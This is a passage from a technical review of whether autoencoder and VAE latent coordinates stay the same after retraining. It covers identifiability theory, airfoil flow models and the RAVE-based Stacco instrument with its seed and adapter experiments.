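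The premise can fail for PCA, which gives the same axes every time on the same file, apart from sign. A UDR comparison would therefore give it a perfect score, even though its axes can mix several features, as they did for the head-and-neck scans. Agreement shows that the loss and the data favour certain coordinates, but those coordinates need not match anything a person would name.

In the settings Duan and colleagues tested, agreement and meaning did tend to occur together. They applied UDR to 3,600 of Locatello and colleagues' models, trained on the sprites and Shapes3D. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when UDR also compared models across settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. UDR also had a correlation of 0.80 with how fairly a classifier built on the codes treated different groups.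 Five comparisons per model were enough to produce usable rankings.

These data suit the premise, because their makers chose independent factors with different effects on the pixels. Duan and colleagues rely on Rolínek and colleagues' theory for the claim that disentangled VAEs learn similar representations, and acknowledge that little theory supports the claim that entangled ones learn different representations. They also warn that UDR cannot be used to find a single good model among bad ones, and that it often ranks models higher when they have dropped some of the factors.

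UDR is more direct evidence about stability. A low score means that retraining with a new seed did not produce the same coordinates, even after allowing for changes in order and sign. Ordinary VAEs scored low, and more β-VAEs scored high as $\beta$ increased. On the sprites, no FactorVAE or DIP-VAE model scored high at any of the six settings.

### Auxiliary variables and time

The theorem applies only when the training data consist of separate, unlabelled examples. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* adds an auxiliary variable $u$ that is observed with each example, such as a class label, a time or a place of origin. The factors must be independent for each value of $u$, and their distributions must change with $u$.

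Suppose two workshops each cut half of the rectangles, with the same average width and height. In the first, widths have a standard deviation of 10 mm and heights 5 mm. In the second, widths have a standard deviation of 5 mm and heights 10 mm. In the combined file, width and height vary equally, and two coordinates at 45 degrees to them are also uncorrelated. But those two coordinates have a correlation of −0.6 within the first workshop and +0.6 within the second. Only the width and height axes are uncorrelated in both workshops, so a model that is given each rectangle's workshop can find them.

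Two workshops are enough here because only a rotation is left undetermined. The paper's theorem allows any decoder that gives different codes different outputs. If there are $n$ factors, and $k$ numbers describe how each factor's distribution depends on $u$, the theorem requires $nk + 1$ suitably different values of $u$. For two Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, that is five workshops. Under mild further conditions, every model that fits the data perfectly then has the true factors as its coordinates, though their order may differ and each may be separately distorted. But if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change with $u$, rotations remain possible.

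The researchers tested this on artificial data with five factors and 40 values of $u$. Their model's coordinates had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true factors after matching, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover them. The data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the test shows that training can reach the solution but not that real data satisfy them. The researchers later withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete data because they found an error in the proof.

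Time can play the same role. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that independent factors in a time series must also be independent of one another's past values, which adds many constraints. If each factor depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian, the factors are identifiable up to their order and a monotonic distortion, so moving a slider for such a coordinate may change the factor unevenly but always in the same direction. If the method relies instead on variances that change over time, the simplest models recover only the square of each factor, so a coordinate would have the same value for a rectangle 8 mm wider than average and one 8 mm narrower. Both methods need data with temporal structure, such as recordings, so they don't apply to a database of separate airfoils.

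### Pairs and a few labels

Pairs of related examples can also rule out mixed coordinates. If two rectangles differ only in width, a code with separate width and height coordinates changes in one coordinate, while a rotated code changes in two. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves identifiability, under technical assumptions, for pairs that share a random subset of their factors. As *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) explains, the method needs only the number of factors that changed, not which ones, and this number can differ between pairs. The pairs also help users choose between trained models without labels.

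The guarantee depends on the kind of weak supervision. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* works out what three kinds can and cannot ensure: labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a known factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

A small number of labels may be enough in practice. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports that imprecise labels for roughly 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the examples were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets. For the 737,280 sprites, that is about 74 to 3,700 images. The labels also specify what a coordinate should mean, which a theorem about unlabelled data cannot do.

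### Restrictions on the decoder

Limiting the decoder is another way to exclude the theorem's alternative models. The strictest useful limit is a linear decoder. Linear ICA then recovers independent factors up to order, sign and scale, if they are not Gaussian. When widths and heights are evenly spread with equal variance, PCA has no preferred axes, but linear ICA can find width and height from the corners of the square they form.

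Nonlinear decoders need subtler constraints. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that conformal maps, which preserve angles, give a unique solution in two dimensions, but only up to a rotation, so individual latent dimensions could still change. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that if a decoder has as many latent dimensions as observed numbers, and the columns of its Jacobian are orthogonal and have length 1, then it must be linear apart from a constant shift. Useful conditions therefore have to be weaker, such as orthogonal columns of different lengths, or latent dimensions that each affect only some of the observed numbers.

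Several recent proofs develop the second idea. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses a penalty on the number of non-zero entries in the Jacobian, and identifies all factors up to order and a separate distortion of each. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) reaches the same kind of result from the pattern of which factors affect which measurements. One of its conditions requires, for each factor, a group of measurements that together depend on all the factors, one of which adds only that factor. The edges of a rectangle satisfy this condition, since the left edge depends only on width and the top edge only on height. The outline of an airfoil probably does not, because thickness and camber both move almost every point. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) starts from a weaker result, which fixes the code only up to some invertible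 map, and shows that if the factors are independent and further conditions hold, this map can only reorder the factors and distort each one separately.

A linear decoder can remove the distortions as well. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models how the internal activity of a language model changes over time. Under its general theorem, each coordinate may still be distorted, but with a linear encoder and decoder, only the coordinates' order and scale remain undetermined. All these proofs compare models that fit the data distribution perfectly, so they don't establish how close a finite training run will come.

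Identifying factors that influence one another requires different information. If someone shades wider rectangles darker, width and shade are not independent. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews results for such cases with linear decoders. Under some assumptions, a coordinate for shade can still partly reflect width, its cause. If the causal relations are linear and the data include an intervention on each factor that overrides its usual causes, the factors are identifiable up to order and scale.

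A theorem can also give a stronger guarantee for one part of a code than for another. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) divides its code for cells into two blocks. In the block whose distribution varies enough between experimental environments, the coordinates are identifiable up to order and scale. The other block is identifiable only up to a linear map, so retraining can mix its coordinates with one another, but not with those in the first block.

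## Autoencoders retrained on the same aerodynamic data

Only retraining an autoencoder can show which parts of its code recur. Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino did this with airflow data in *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (October 2026). They used plain autoencoders rather than VAEs, with a penalty on large encoder weights. Each run used new random initial weights and a new random selection of training cases.

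The researchers compared the resulting codes with angle of attack, camber, lift and drag. A person chooses the angle of attack, which is the airfoil's tilt to the oncoming air, and the camber, which is the curvature of its midline. Lift and drag result from the flow. Lift is the force at right angles to the oncoming air, and drag is the force along it.

### Thin airfoils

The simplest data come from the classical theory of infinitely thin airfoils. The 55 cases combine five midlines, whose maximum cambers range from 0 to 8 per cent of the chord, with 11 angles from 0 to 10 degrees. Each case consists of the pressure difference between the lower and upper surfaces at 257 points. In this theory, the pressure difference is one fixed pattern multiplied by the angle plus another multiplied by the camber, so all 55 cases lie on a flat sheet, as the rectangles did, and two coordinates can describe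 them.

The networks were nonlinear and could have bent the sheet, but they kept it flat. Tognaccini and colleagues show four runs and report that all further runs that converged had the same structure. They then used ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large coefficients, to predict the angle $\alpha$ from the two coordinates:

$$\alpha \approx b_0 + b_1 V_1 + b_2 V_2 .$$

They fitted camber in the same way. On cases left out of the fit, $R^2$ was at least 0.9999 for both properties in all four runs.

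Two other fits compare the whole arrangement of codes with a grid of angle against camber. Let each row of $X$ hold the standardised angle and camber of one case, and let the same row of $Z$ hold its code, with the averages subtracted from both. Procrustes analysis may only rotate or reflect the codes and change their overall size. An affine fit may use any matrix, so it can also stretch the two directions by different amounts and slant them. The errors that remain are

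$$E_P = \min_{s,\,R^\top R = I} \frac{\lVert sZR - X \rVert}{\lVert X \rVert}, \qquad E_A = \min_{A} \frac{\lVert ZA - X \rVert}{\lVert X \rVert}.$$

The Procrustes error ranged from 0.16 to 0.35 over the four runs, while the affine error never exceeded 0.0032. The squared error is the share of the variance that a fit leaves unexplained, which was 3 to 12 per cent for the Procrustes fits and at most 0.001 per cent for the affine fits.

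The gap between the errors indicates how distorted the codes are. If a code is exactly linear and stretches the grid by $s_1$ in one direction and by $s_2$ at right angles to it, then

$$E_P = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{\sqrt{2(s_1^2 + s_2^2)}} .$$

The published errors correspond to codes stretched about 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in one direction as in the other. This can happen because the two latent dimensions use different units, which is harmless, or because their axes are not perpendicular, which mixes the properties. The penalty on the encoder's weights does not rule out non-perpendicular axes, since the decoder's weights can grow to compensate.

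PCA produced the same sheet, with the grid rotated and rescaled, so the result is not specific to autoencoders. Tognaccini and colleagues list the lack of comparisons with other methods as a limitation of the study.

### Joint recovery and single coordinates

None of these scores measures whether a single latent coordinate controls a single property. In the table, $a$ and $m$ are angle and camber, which vary independently and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. All four hypothetical codes have an affine error of 0, and a linear formula that uses both coordinates recovers both properties with an $R^2$ of 1.

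| Code $(V_1, V_2)$ | Procrustes error | $R^2$ for angle from $V_1$ alone | Effect of raising $V_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a,\; m)$ | 0 | 1 | Angle rises |
| $(2a,\; m)$ | 0.32 | 1 | Angle rises |
| $\big((a+m)/\sqrt2,\; (m-a)/\sqrt2\big)$ | 0 | 0.5 | Angle and camber rise equally |
| $(a,\; a+m)$ | 0.41 | 1 | Angle rises and camber falls |

The Procrustes fit removes any rotation before measuring the error, so a slider can change several properties at once even when the error is low. In the second row, a slider is useful despite a high error. In the last row, even a perfect score for $V_1$ alone is misleading, because moving $V_1$ while holding $V_2$ fixed also changes the camber.

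For the thin airfoils, the plane of codes is reproducible, but the individual axes may not be. Each run contains an almost exact affine copy of the same grid, so multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant shift would convert the presets of one run into those of another. But a designer who labels $V_1$ "angle" in one run can't assume that the label will fit $V_1$ in another. Tognaccini and colleagues say that the coordinates vary with the starting weights while the physical organisation recurs. They report no single-coordinate scores for their two-coordinate models.

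### One coordinate for a Joukowski airfoil

A single latent coordinate cannot be rotated into or mixed with others. The researchers tested this case on a symmetric Joukowski airfoil, a shape whose frictionless flow has an exact formula. The data were pressure fields at every whole-degree angle of attack from 0 to 90. Real air would separate from the airfoil at most of these angles, but the researchers included them to make the problem harder than it would be with small angles alone.

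Any quantity that rises or falls steadily with the angle could serve as the latent coordinate, including the angle itself. In all four runs shown, the coordinate instead followed the curve of the minimum pressure on the airfoil. Tognaccini and colleagues then trained 100 autoencoders, varying the number of layers, the filter sizes and other architectural settings. After they rescaled every coordinate to a common range, the median closely matched the rescaled minimum pressure.

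This is the study's best evidence for a single coordinate that keeps its meaning. The first principal component follows the same curve, and the researchers attribute both results to the strong suction near the nose, which accounts for most of the variation in the pressure fields. Pressure at a fixed point near the nose would probably give a similar curve, so the match does not show that the coordinate tracks the minimum pressure specifically. "Angle of attack" would also be a correct label, though equal steps in the coordinate would give unequal steps in angle. The rescaling hides differences in sign and units, so a saved value could still mean something different after retraining.

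The researchers next added two velocity components to the data and gave the autoencoder two coordinates. The codes now formed a curve like the graph of lift against angle. A linear formula recovered both lift and angle with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in all four runs, and the affine error was between 0.027 and 0.050. These scores are easier to reach than they look, because lift is proportional to the sine of the angle here. Over this range, a code that recorded only the angle would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96 for lift.

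### Separated flows

A wing stalls when, at large angles, air stops following its upper surface and it loses lift. To include stall, the researchers simulated 124 flows around four symmetric airfoils, with thicknesses from 4 to 10 per cent of the chord, at angles from 0 to 30 degrees. Each example contained the pressure, two velocity components and the positions of the grid points. The autoencoder again had two coordinates. The table gives the $R^2$ of the linear formulas, each of which uses both coordinates.

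| Run | Angle of attack | Thickness | Lift | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.909 | 0.288 | 0.773 | 0.891 |
| b | 0.876 | 0.128 | 0.838 | 0.864 |
| c | 0.935 | 0.279 | 0.827 | 0.903 |
| d | 0.908 | 0.200 | 0.842 | 0.886 |

Angle and drag pass the 0.85 threshold that the researchers took from *AeroJEPA*, lift falls just short, and thickness is far below. The Delft shape model had a coordinate for thickness, but its data were outlines. Here the data are mostly air, and thickness changes the flow much less than angle does. The plotted codes still reproduce the effect of thickness on the stall angle and the maximum lift, so the code must contain thickness in a curved form that a linear formula mostly misses.

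Tognaccini and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder's codes are organised more by the flow's response than by the parameters that generated the data. They add that drag's score may come partly from its link with angle. They also warn that the organisation may depend on how the data are normalised and how the loss weights each quantity, since these choices determine which features dominate the reconstruction error.

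The affine errors look poor at first, at 0.30 to 0.37 for the pair of angle and drag. For an ordinary least-squares fit to all the data, however,

$$E_A^2 = 1 - \frac{R_\alpha^2 + R_{\text{drag}}^2}{2},$$

so an error of 0.30 means that the two coordinates account for about 91 per cent of the combined variance. The error adds no information about single axes, because it is computed from the same joint fits. Nor do the tables show how well a matrix would convert one run's codes into another's, since they compare each run only with the physical quantities. The three-seed comparison in *Compact representation of transonic airfoil buffet flows with observable-augmented machine learning*, whose model also learned to predict lift, likewise concerns only the overall shape of the codes.

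In an earlier experiment, *Machine Learning to Predict Aerodynamic Stall* (Saetta, Tognaccini and Iaccarino, 2022) trained a plain autoencoder with three coordinates on flows around thicker symmetric airfoils, then lowered only the third coordinate, by 0.15. The decoded pressures changed roughly as if the angle of attack had dropped by 4 degrees, but the outline of the airfoil also changed, by different amounts at different angles.

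The researchers took this as a sign that users cannot change the coordinates arbitrarily. Only angle and thickness varied in the data, so the codes lay on a surface within the three-dimensional latent space. Changing one coordinate could move a code off that surface, which is one possible explanation for the distortion. Some of the distortion may also be reconstruction error, because the outline makes up only about 0.2 per cent of what the decoder reproduces.

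### A coordinate reserved for viscosity

A designer can reserve a coordinate for a property instead of hoping that it will get one. In *Multi-fidelity autoencoders*, Saetta, Massa and colleagues (2026) introduced a staged method for combining many simulations that need little computation with a few that need much more, and tested it on nozzle jets. The later airfoil study calls the method AESTAR (autoencoder with sequential training and adaptive resolution).

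For the airfoils, the cheap simulations leave out viscosity, the internal friction of air, and the expensive ones include it. The strength of viscous effects depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the air's inertia with its viscosity, so a higher number means that viscosity matters less. The data cover four symmetric airfoils at 17 angles, each without viscosity and at three Reynolds numbers, for a total of 272 flows. Training has two stages:

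1. A plain autoencoder with two coordinates learns the flows without viscosity.
2. A new autoencoder with three coordinates learns all the flows. An extra term in the loss forces its first two coordinates to match those from stage 1, while the third, $V_3$, is free to describe what viscosity adds.

The decoder produces a flow without viscosity when $V_3 = 0$, and adds the effect of the thin layer of slowed air next to the surface when $V_3$ is set to its value for a viscous flow. For one airfoil at 10 degrees, the researchers compared the resulting change in pressure with a calculation by Xfoil, a standard airfoil program, and the two agreed well.

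At an angle of attack of zero, the size of $V_3$ follows

$$|V_3| \approx 8.04\, Re^{-0.2545},$$

where $Re$ is the Reynolds number. The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.997. Raising the Reynolds number tenfold therefore reduces $|V_3|$ by about 44 per cent. The exponent is close to −1/4, which looks like a physical law, but Tognaccini and colleagues caution that it belongs to the learned coordinate and may not be unique. A second model could store $V_3^3$ and let its decoder take the cube root. Its flows would be identical, zero would still mean no viscosity, and the exponent would be −0.76. The fit also covers only three Reynolds numbers. The researchers regard two findings as robust: $|V_3|$ changes steadily with the Reynolds number for every airfoil, and the decoder turns it into the correct viscous effect.

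"Reynolds number" would still be a poor label for $V_3$, and "viscous correction" describes it better. $V_3$ also grows with the angle of attack and varies with thickness, much as drag does, so one value of $V_3$ can correspond to different Reynolds numbers at different angles.

Someone has to separate the flows without viscosity from the rest, and that choice gives $V_3$ its meaning. The researchers still call the method unsupervised, since nobody supplies Reynolds numbers during training. They describe only one AESTAR model. Repeating both stages could give $V_3$ a different sign or scale, and the other two coordinates would follow whatever axes the new first stage found.

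### A VAE with separate coordinates for speed and angle

Kang, Yang and Yee (2022), in *Physics-aware Reduced-order Modeling of Transonic Flow via β-Variational Autoencoder*, scored single coordinates. They simulated 500 flows around one airfoil, varying only the angle of attack, from 0 to 3 degrees, and the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), from 0.5 to 0.8. Each of their β-VAEs had 16 coordinates, of which four remained active at $\beta = 30$, three at 100 and two at 1,000. Larger values made the reconstructions much worse. The values of $\beta$ are large because the reconstruction error is a sum over nearly 200,000 numbers per flow.

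At $\beta = 1{,}000$, one active coordinate followed the Mach number and the other followed the angle. Kang and colleagues compared formulas that use one coordinate with formulas that use both. For proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), the name for PCA in fluid mechanics, they report only the scores for formulas that use both. The single-coordinate figures in the POD row are estimates from the squared coefficients of the published formulas. This method works because POD coordinates are uncorrelated.

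| Model | Mach: both coordinates | Mach: best single one | Angle: both coordinates | Angle: best single one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| POD | 0.949 | about 0.74 | 0.994 | about 0.80 |

POD does as well as the β-VAE or better on the joint scores, but worse on the single-coordinate scores, because each POD coordinate mixes speed and angle. Traversals showed the same difference. In the β-VAE, one coordinate made a shock wave appear and the other changed the suction near the nose, while each POD coordinate affected both features.

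The plain autoencoder in this study had 16 active coordinates, and the two most prominent showed no clear relation to speed or angle. This does not necessarily contradict the October 2026 results, because Kang and colleagues looked at only two of the 16 coordinates, while Tognaccini and colleagues applied a formula to every coordinate of a very small code. A linear formula applied to all 16 might have recovered both speed and angle.

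Kang and colleagues do not report results from a second random seed. The active coordinates were numbers 6, 8, 11 and 15 in the model trained at $\beta = 30$; 8, 11 and 15 in the next model; and 8 and 11 in the one after that. The models probably started from the same random weights, because this much overlap would otherwise be unlikely. The researchers did find the same separation in a much smaller, noisy version of their data, which is some evidence that it wasn't an accident of one training run.

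Results from another flow problem are less encouraging. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on fluid moving through a porous material, where two factors determined how easily the fluid could pass at each point. Two models that differed only in their starting weights reached similar losses (−9.50 and −9.42), but the first separated the factors almost perfectly while the second mixed them. Across ten models trained at each of five data sizes, the results ranged from nearly perfect separation to nearly complete mixing.

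The two problems differ in ways that could matter. Jacobsen and Duraisamy used $\beta = 1$ and drew both factors from the same standard Gaussian, which has no preferred axes. Kang and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, and their speeds and angles covered a rectangular range. Retraining the transonic model from many seeds would show how much these differences help, but nobody has done this.

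Even when autoencoders learn the same features, they can put them on different coordinates. Schwarz, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders*, studied a repeating flow past two plates with three kinds of autoencoder. They trained each kind five times at every penalty strength. The reconstruction error barely changed between repeats, but the correlation between the two coordinates varied more. In the models they examined by traversal, one coordinate moved the pattern of horizontal velocity sideways and the other moved it up and down. The sideways shift was on the first coordinate in two kinds of model and on the second in the β-VAE, so labels carried over between the β-VAE and either of the others would be reversed.

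## A neural musical instrument whose controls changed after retraining

When two flow models store the same features on different coordinates, an engineer can compare their traversals and relabel the axes, but a musician who has learned to play a decoder by hand has to relearn the gestures. Musicians already play such decoders as instruments. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes them as small models, trained on hours of recordings and able to run on a laptop, whose players need to know what a gesture changes in the sound and how quickly the sound responds. In *Stacco*, Privato, Shepardson and colleagues (2024) built such an instrument, retrained its model from different seeds, and asked people to replay their own short pieces on a changed model.

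### How RAVE produces its controls

The model behind the instrument is RAVE (Realtime Audio Variational autoEncoder), which Caillon and Esling (2021) designed for live use. In the first of two training stages, the encoder and decoder train together as a VAE. The reconstruction error compares the strength of each frequency in the original and the copy, and ignores phase because two sounds that sound alike can have very different waveforms. In the second stage, the encoder stays frozen while the decoder trains against another network, which learns to distinguish real recordings from generated ones. This improves the sound without changing the codes. Training the original model took about six days on one graphics processor.

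The encoder produces 128 coordinates, many of them inactive. To find the useful part of the code, Caillon and Esling apply PCA to it after training. They use the encoder's means and leave out the added noise, because an inactive coordinate has a constant mean but its noisy value varies as much as any other. They then keep the smallest number $r$ of principal axes for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le r} S_i}{\sum_i S_i} \ge f .$$

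Here $S_i$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the codes along axis $i$, and $f$ is a fidelity between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. If the values of $S_i$ are 10, 6, 3 and 1, a fidelity of 0.95 keeps three axes. The finished encoder includes this change of axes, and the finished decoder fills the discarded axes with random noise and then reverses the change.

A musician therefore gets between 4 and 32 numbers, ordered by decreasing variance and updated about 23 times a second. Sending a sound through the whole model gives it the character of the training recordings. The musician can also override the numbers with sliders or sensors, or override just one and let an incoming sound supply the rest.

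These controls are the principal axes that PCA finds in the VAE's latent code, not the VAE's own coordinates. Even if the VAE's independent noise had separated two features into different coordinates, PCA could mix them again.

### Magnets, loudness and the sign of an axis

Stacco is an oval wooden board with four magnetic sensors underneath, each surrounded by fixed magnets. The player throws or slides magnetic spheres across the board, and the fixed magnets pull them in. Each sensor measures the field in two dimensions, so the board sends out eight continuously changing numbers. The four fields overlap, and moving one sphere can change several numbers at once. The makers designed it this way because the coordinates of a RAVE model also affect one another. In *Stacco interview with Nicola Privato and Giacomo Lepri*, Lepri, one of the makers, told Bela that playing Stacco is almost like training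 your body to "feel" the algorithm.

In RAVE models trained on recordings with clear changes in level, the first coordinate usually follows loudness. Stacco's makers relied on this for their user study. They drove the first coordinate with a combination of how fast the sensor readings were changing and how far they were from their values on an empty board. As a result, the instrument was silent at rest, a quick movement triggered a short sound, and holding a sphere against the magnetic pull sustained one. The eight individual sensor readings controlled coordinates 2 to 9.

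PCA does not fix the sign of an axis, so the first coordinate may rise with loudness in one model and fall with it in the next. Privato and colleagues discovered this while playing, when they switched models and gestures that had been loud became silent, and vice versa. $N$ coordinates have $2^N$ equally valid combinations of signs, which is 4,096 for 12 coordinates and about 4.2 million for 22.

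They fixed the signs in five steps:

1. Draw random sequences of codes from the standard Gaussian.
2. Decode them into sound.
3. At each time step, measure the average size of the differences between successive audio samples.
4. Correlate this measurement with each coordinate.
5. Reverse every coordinate whose correlation is negative, and build the reversal into the model.

The measurement in step 3 rises with both loudness and brightness. For a pure low tone, it roughly doubles if either the amplitude or the frequency doubles. So after the correction, raising a coordinate tends to make the sound louder or brighter, which is what musicians expect a control to do.

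The correction changes only the direction of each coordinate, so it does not strengthen any link with loudness or separate mixed features. If a coordinate has almost no correlation with the measurement, a tiny difference between two runs can still give it opposite signs.

### Three seeds for each set of recordings

With the signs aligned, Privato and colleagues tested whether retraining gives the same coordinates. They trained three models on electric guitar recordings and three on soprano saxophone. The models for each instrument had the same data and settings but different seeds, which changed the starting weights, the noise and the order of the data. The guitar models had 22 coordinates and the saxophone models had 12. The researchers encoded the same recordings with two models at a time and correlated every coordinate of one with every coordinate of the other.

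Only the first one to three coordinates were similar between runs, depending on the recordings. Correlations for the rest were scattered, clustering only vaguely around the matching positions. The researchers took this to mean that the models had learned different representations of the sound.

After retraining, a player would still have the most important control, but at least six of the nine coordinates Stacco uses would do something different.

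### A matrix from one run to another

Scattered correlations can arise even if two models hold the same information. Suppose that model A has separate coordinates for loudness, brightness and breathiness, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which are uncorrelated and measured in standard deviations. Model B has

$$b_1 = a_1, \qquad b_2 = 0.6\,a_2 + 0.8\,a_3, \qquad b_3 = 0.8\,a_2 - 0.6\,a_3 .$$

Neither $b_2$ nor $b_3$ matches one old coordinate, yet a simple formula gives both exactly.

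To look for such a formula between real models, Privato and colleagues fitted an adapter. They encoded the training recordings with both models and put the codes into two tables, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with one row for each time step and one column for each coordinate. They then found the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Z_A W - Z_B \rVert .$$

For two guitar models, $W$ has 22 × 22 = 484 entries. Fitting them is an ordinary least-squares problem that a laptop solves quickly, without training the networks further. The codes already average zero, so the fit needs no constant term.

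Because PCA makes the coordinates of model A uncorrelated on these recordings, the solution is simple. The entry that links $a_i$ to $b_j$ is their correlation $r_{ij}$ multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, and the share of the variance in $b_j$ that the adapter explains is

$$R_j^2 = \sum_i r_{ij}^2 .$$

A new coordinate could correlate at only 0.21 with each of the 22 old ones and still be completely determined by them, since $22 \times 0.21^2$ is about 1.

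When the researchers passed the codes of one guitar model through an adapter, each adapted coordinate correlated strongly with its counterpart in the second model and hardly at all with the others. Comparing a model with itself gave nearly the same pattern. Sound encoded by one model, adapted, and decoded by the other was almost as faithful as sound that had gone through either model alone. The researchers concluded that RAVE models trained under similar conditions learn latent spaces that are similar only up to an arbitrary linear transformation.

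That transformation is probably not just a rotation. If one run's raw codes were a rotated copy of another's, RAVE's PCA step would align both to the same principal axes, apart from sign, as long as the variances along those axes were clearly different. So either the runs also stretch the codes differently, or some variances are too similar for PCA to determine the axes. The latter is plausible because the VAE's penalty pulls every active coordinate towards the same total variance of 1.

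An adapter can also connect models trained on different recordings, though less exactly. At least one model then has to encode sounds unlike any in its training data, which can produce extreme values. The researchers limited all values to five standard deviations and added a constant to the formula.

### Replaying a piece on a changed model

Privato and colleagues then tested whether players notice the adapter with five people: a classical pianist (P1), a bass player (P2), two electronic musicians (P3 and P5) and an installation artist with no musical training (P4). Each person first explored Stacco freely, then had ten minutes to compose one or more repeatable pieces lasting 5 to 30 seconds. They could draw notes on a sheet of card that covered the board.

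Each participant performed the piece on the model used to compose it, setting A, and then on settings B and C. B and C shared a second model, but one of them passed the player's controls through an adapter fitted to setting A. The order was random. The researchers asked what had survived of the original, which of the two settings preserved more of its character, and which was more enjoyable. Each participant completed two rounds, for ten in total. In one round, the second model was trained on the same recordings as the first, with a different seed. In the other, it was trained on organ music.

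| Player | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Neither setting resembled the original, except in how the spheres responded to gestures | Same as the first round |
| P2 | Adapted setting sounded strikingly similar, but the unadapted one preserved the piece better | Hard to reproduce the piece on the adapted setting; enjoyed exploring the unadapted one |
| P3 | Unadapted setting closer and more responsive; adapted one disappointing | Adapted setting "more trustworthy" and more fun |
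| P4 | Unadapted setting closer, and more fun because it was more sensitive | Unadapted setting closer |
| P5 | Both settings alike, and quite different from the original | Adapted setting a blend of the original and the unadapted one, and more fun |

The adapter worked as intended in two rounds, but in four, players judged the unadapted model closer to the original. There were too few rounds to tell whether adapters help or do harm, but they show that closely matched codes don't always produce a match that a player recognises. The clearest example is P2, who, like the researchers, heard that the adapted model sounded similar to the original, but found that the darker, unadapted model let the music go where the "inner ear" was leading.

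The study's design made the unadapted model look better than a raw retrained model would have, because all the models had corrected signs and the first coordinate, which was the most likely to match anyway, responded to movement in the same overall way in every setting. P1 noticed only this response. A player who moved to an uncorrected model could have found that gestures that had been loud were now silent, but nobody in the study played an uncorrected model.

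A matrix that works for recordings might also work less well for magnets, for two reasons. Least squares fits $W$ to codes that the encoder produced from real sounds, while the spheres can produce combinations that no recording would. Least squares also makes the adapted values too small where the fit is imperfect. If the adapter explains 64 per cent of the variance in a new coordinate, its output has only 80 per cent of that coordinate's normal range, and if it explains 25 per cent, the range is halved. Correlations ignore scale, so they would not reveal the loss. This shrinkage could be one reason P3 and P4 found the unadapted setting more responsive, and rescaling the adapter's output would be an easy way to check.

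The participants had known the instrument for only minutes. Privato and colleagues expect that a consistent mapping would matter more to experienced players, who could transfer many hours of practice to a new model, but they did not test this. A test would need players who had practised on one Stacco model for months before the researchers replaced it. In *Reflections on Eight Years of Instrument Creation with Machine Learning*, Fiebrink and Sonami (2020) remark that little published work has studied sustained practice with machine-learned instruments, and they examine Laetitia Sonami's own experience of refining one instrument since 2012.

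### Where loudness ends up in other models

The seed experiment suggests that "loudness" is the safest label for a control on a RAVE model. In *Unveiling the Timbre Landscape*, Carvalho, Sousa and colleagues (2024) checked this more broadly on six existing models with 8 to 20 coordinates, which they call "layers". The models' training recordings ranged from chamber music and singing to electric guitar and soprano saxophone. The researchers recorded 191 tenor saxophone samples with different techniques, registers and loudness levels, and examined each model's response one coordinate at a time.

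Jorge Sousa, a professional saxophonist on the team, listened to the output of every coordinate. The researchers also grouped short segments of the samples by loudness level, register or technique, and computed how well each coordinate separated the groups. By this measure, the first coordinate separated loudness levels best in four models, the second did in the guitar model, and the sixth did in one of the singing models. Most models also encoded pitch, but on different coordinates.

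Listening and calculation sometimes give different results. In the guitar model, Sousa heard no response from the second coordinate, although it separated loudness best in the calculation. The soprano saxophone model seemed ineffective by ear because 11 of its 20 coordinates had no audible effect, but all 20 together separated playing techniques well.

Loudness levels overlapped heavily even in the full code with the best score. The researchers used the Davies–Bouldin score, which compares the spread of each group with its distance from the neighbour it overlaps most, so lower scores are better. For loudness levels, the full codes scored from 8.4 to 61.2. At 8.4, the spreads of two neighbouring groups typically add up to more than eight times the distance between their centres. Some overlap is unavoidable because a segment lasts only 40 milliseconds and a loud note also contains quiet moments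 as it starts and fades. The six models differ in data and design, so the study shows how far a loudness label carries over between models in general but doesn't isolate the effect of a new seed.

An orchestral model is another exception. For *TECHNO-UTOPIA*, a concerto with a part for Stacco, Laidlow, Privato and Shepardson (2026) trained RAVE on BBC Philharmonic broadcasts. They explored its eight coordinates by ear and found that the first controlled the "thickness" of the sound, meaning how many instruments seemed to be playing. Loudness was spread over coordinates 2, 4 and 8, so changing it intuitively meant moving several magnets at once. Coordinate 6 followed pitch, and coordinate 7 ran from strings to brass. An orchestra often gets louder because more instruments join in, which may be why the first coordinate controlled thickness. The composer found that this model had no "principal"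 magnet, so Stacco's earlier arrangement, which had a special control for the first coordinate, would have made little sense for it.

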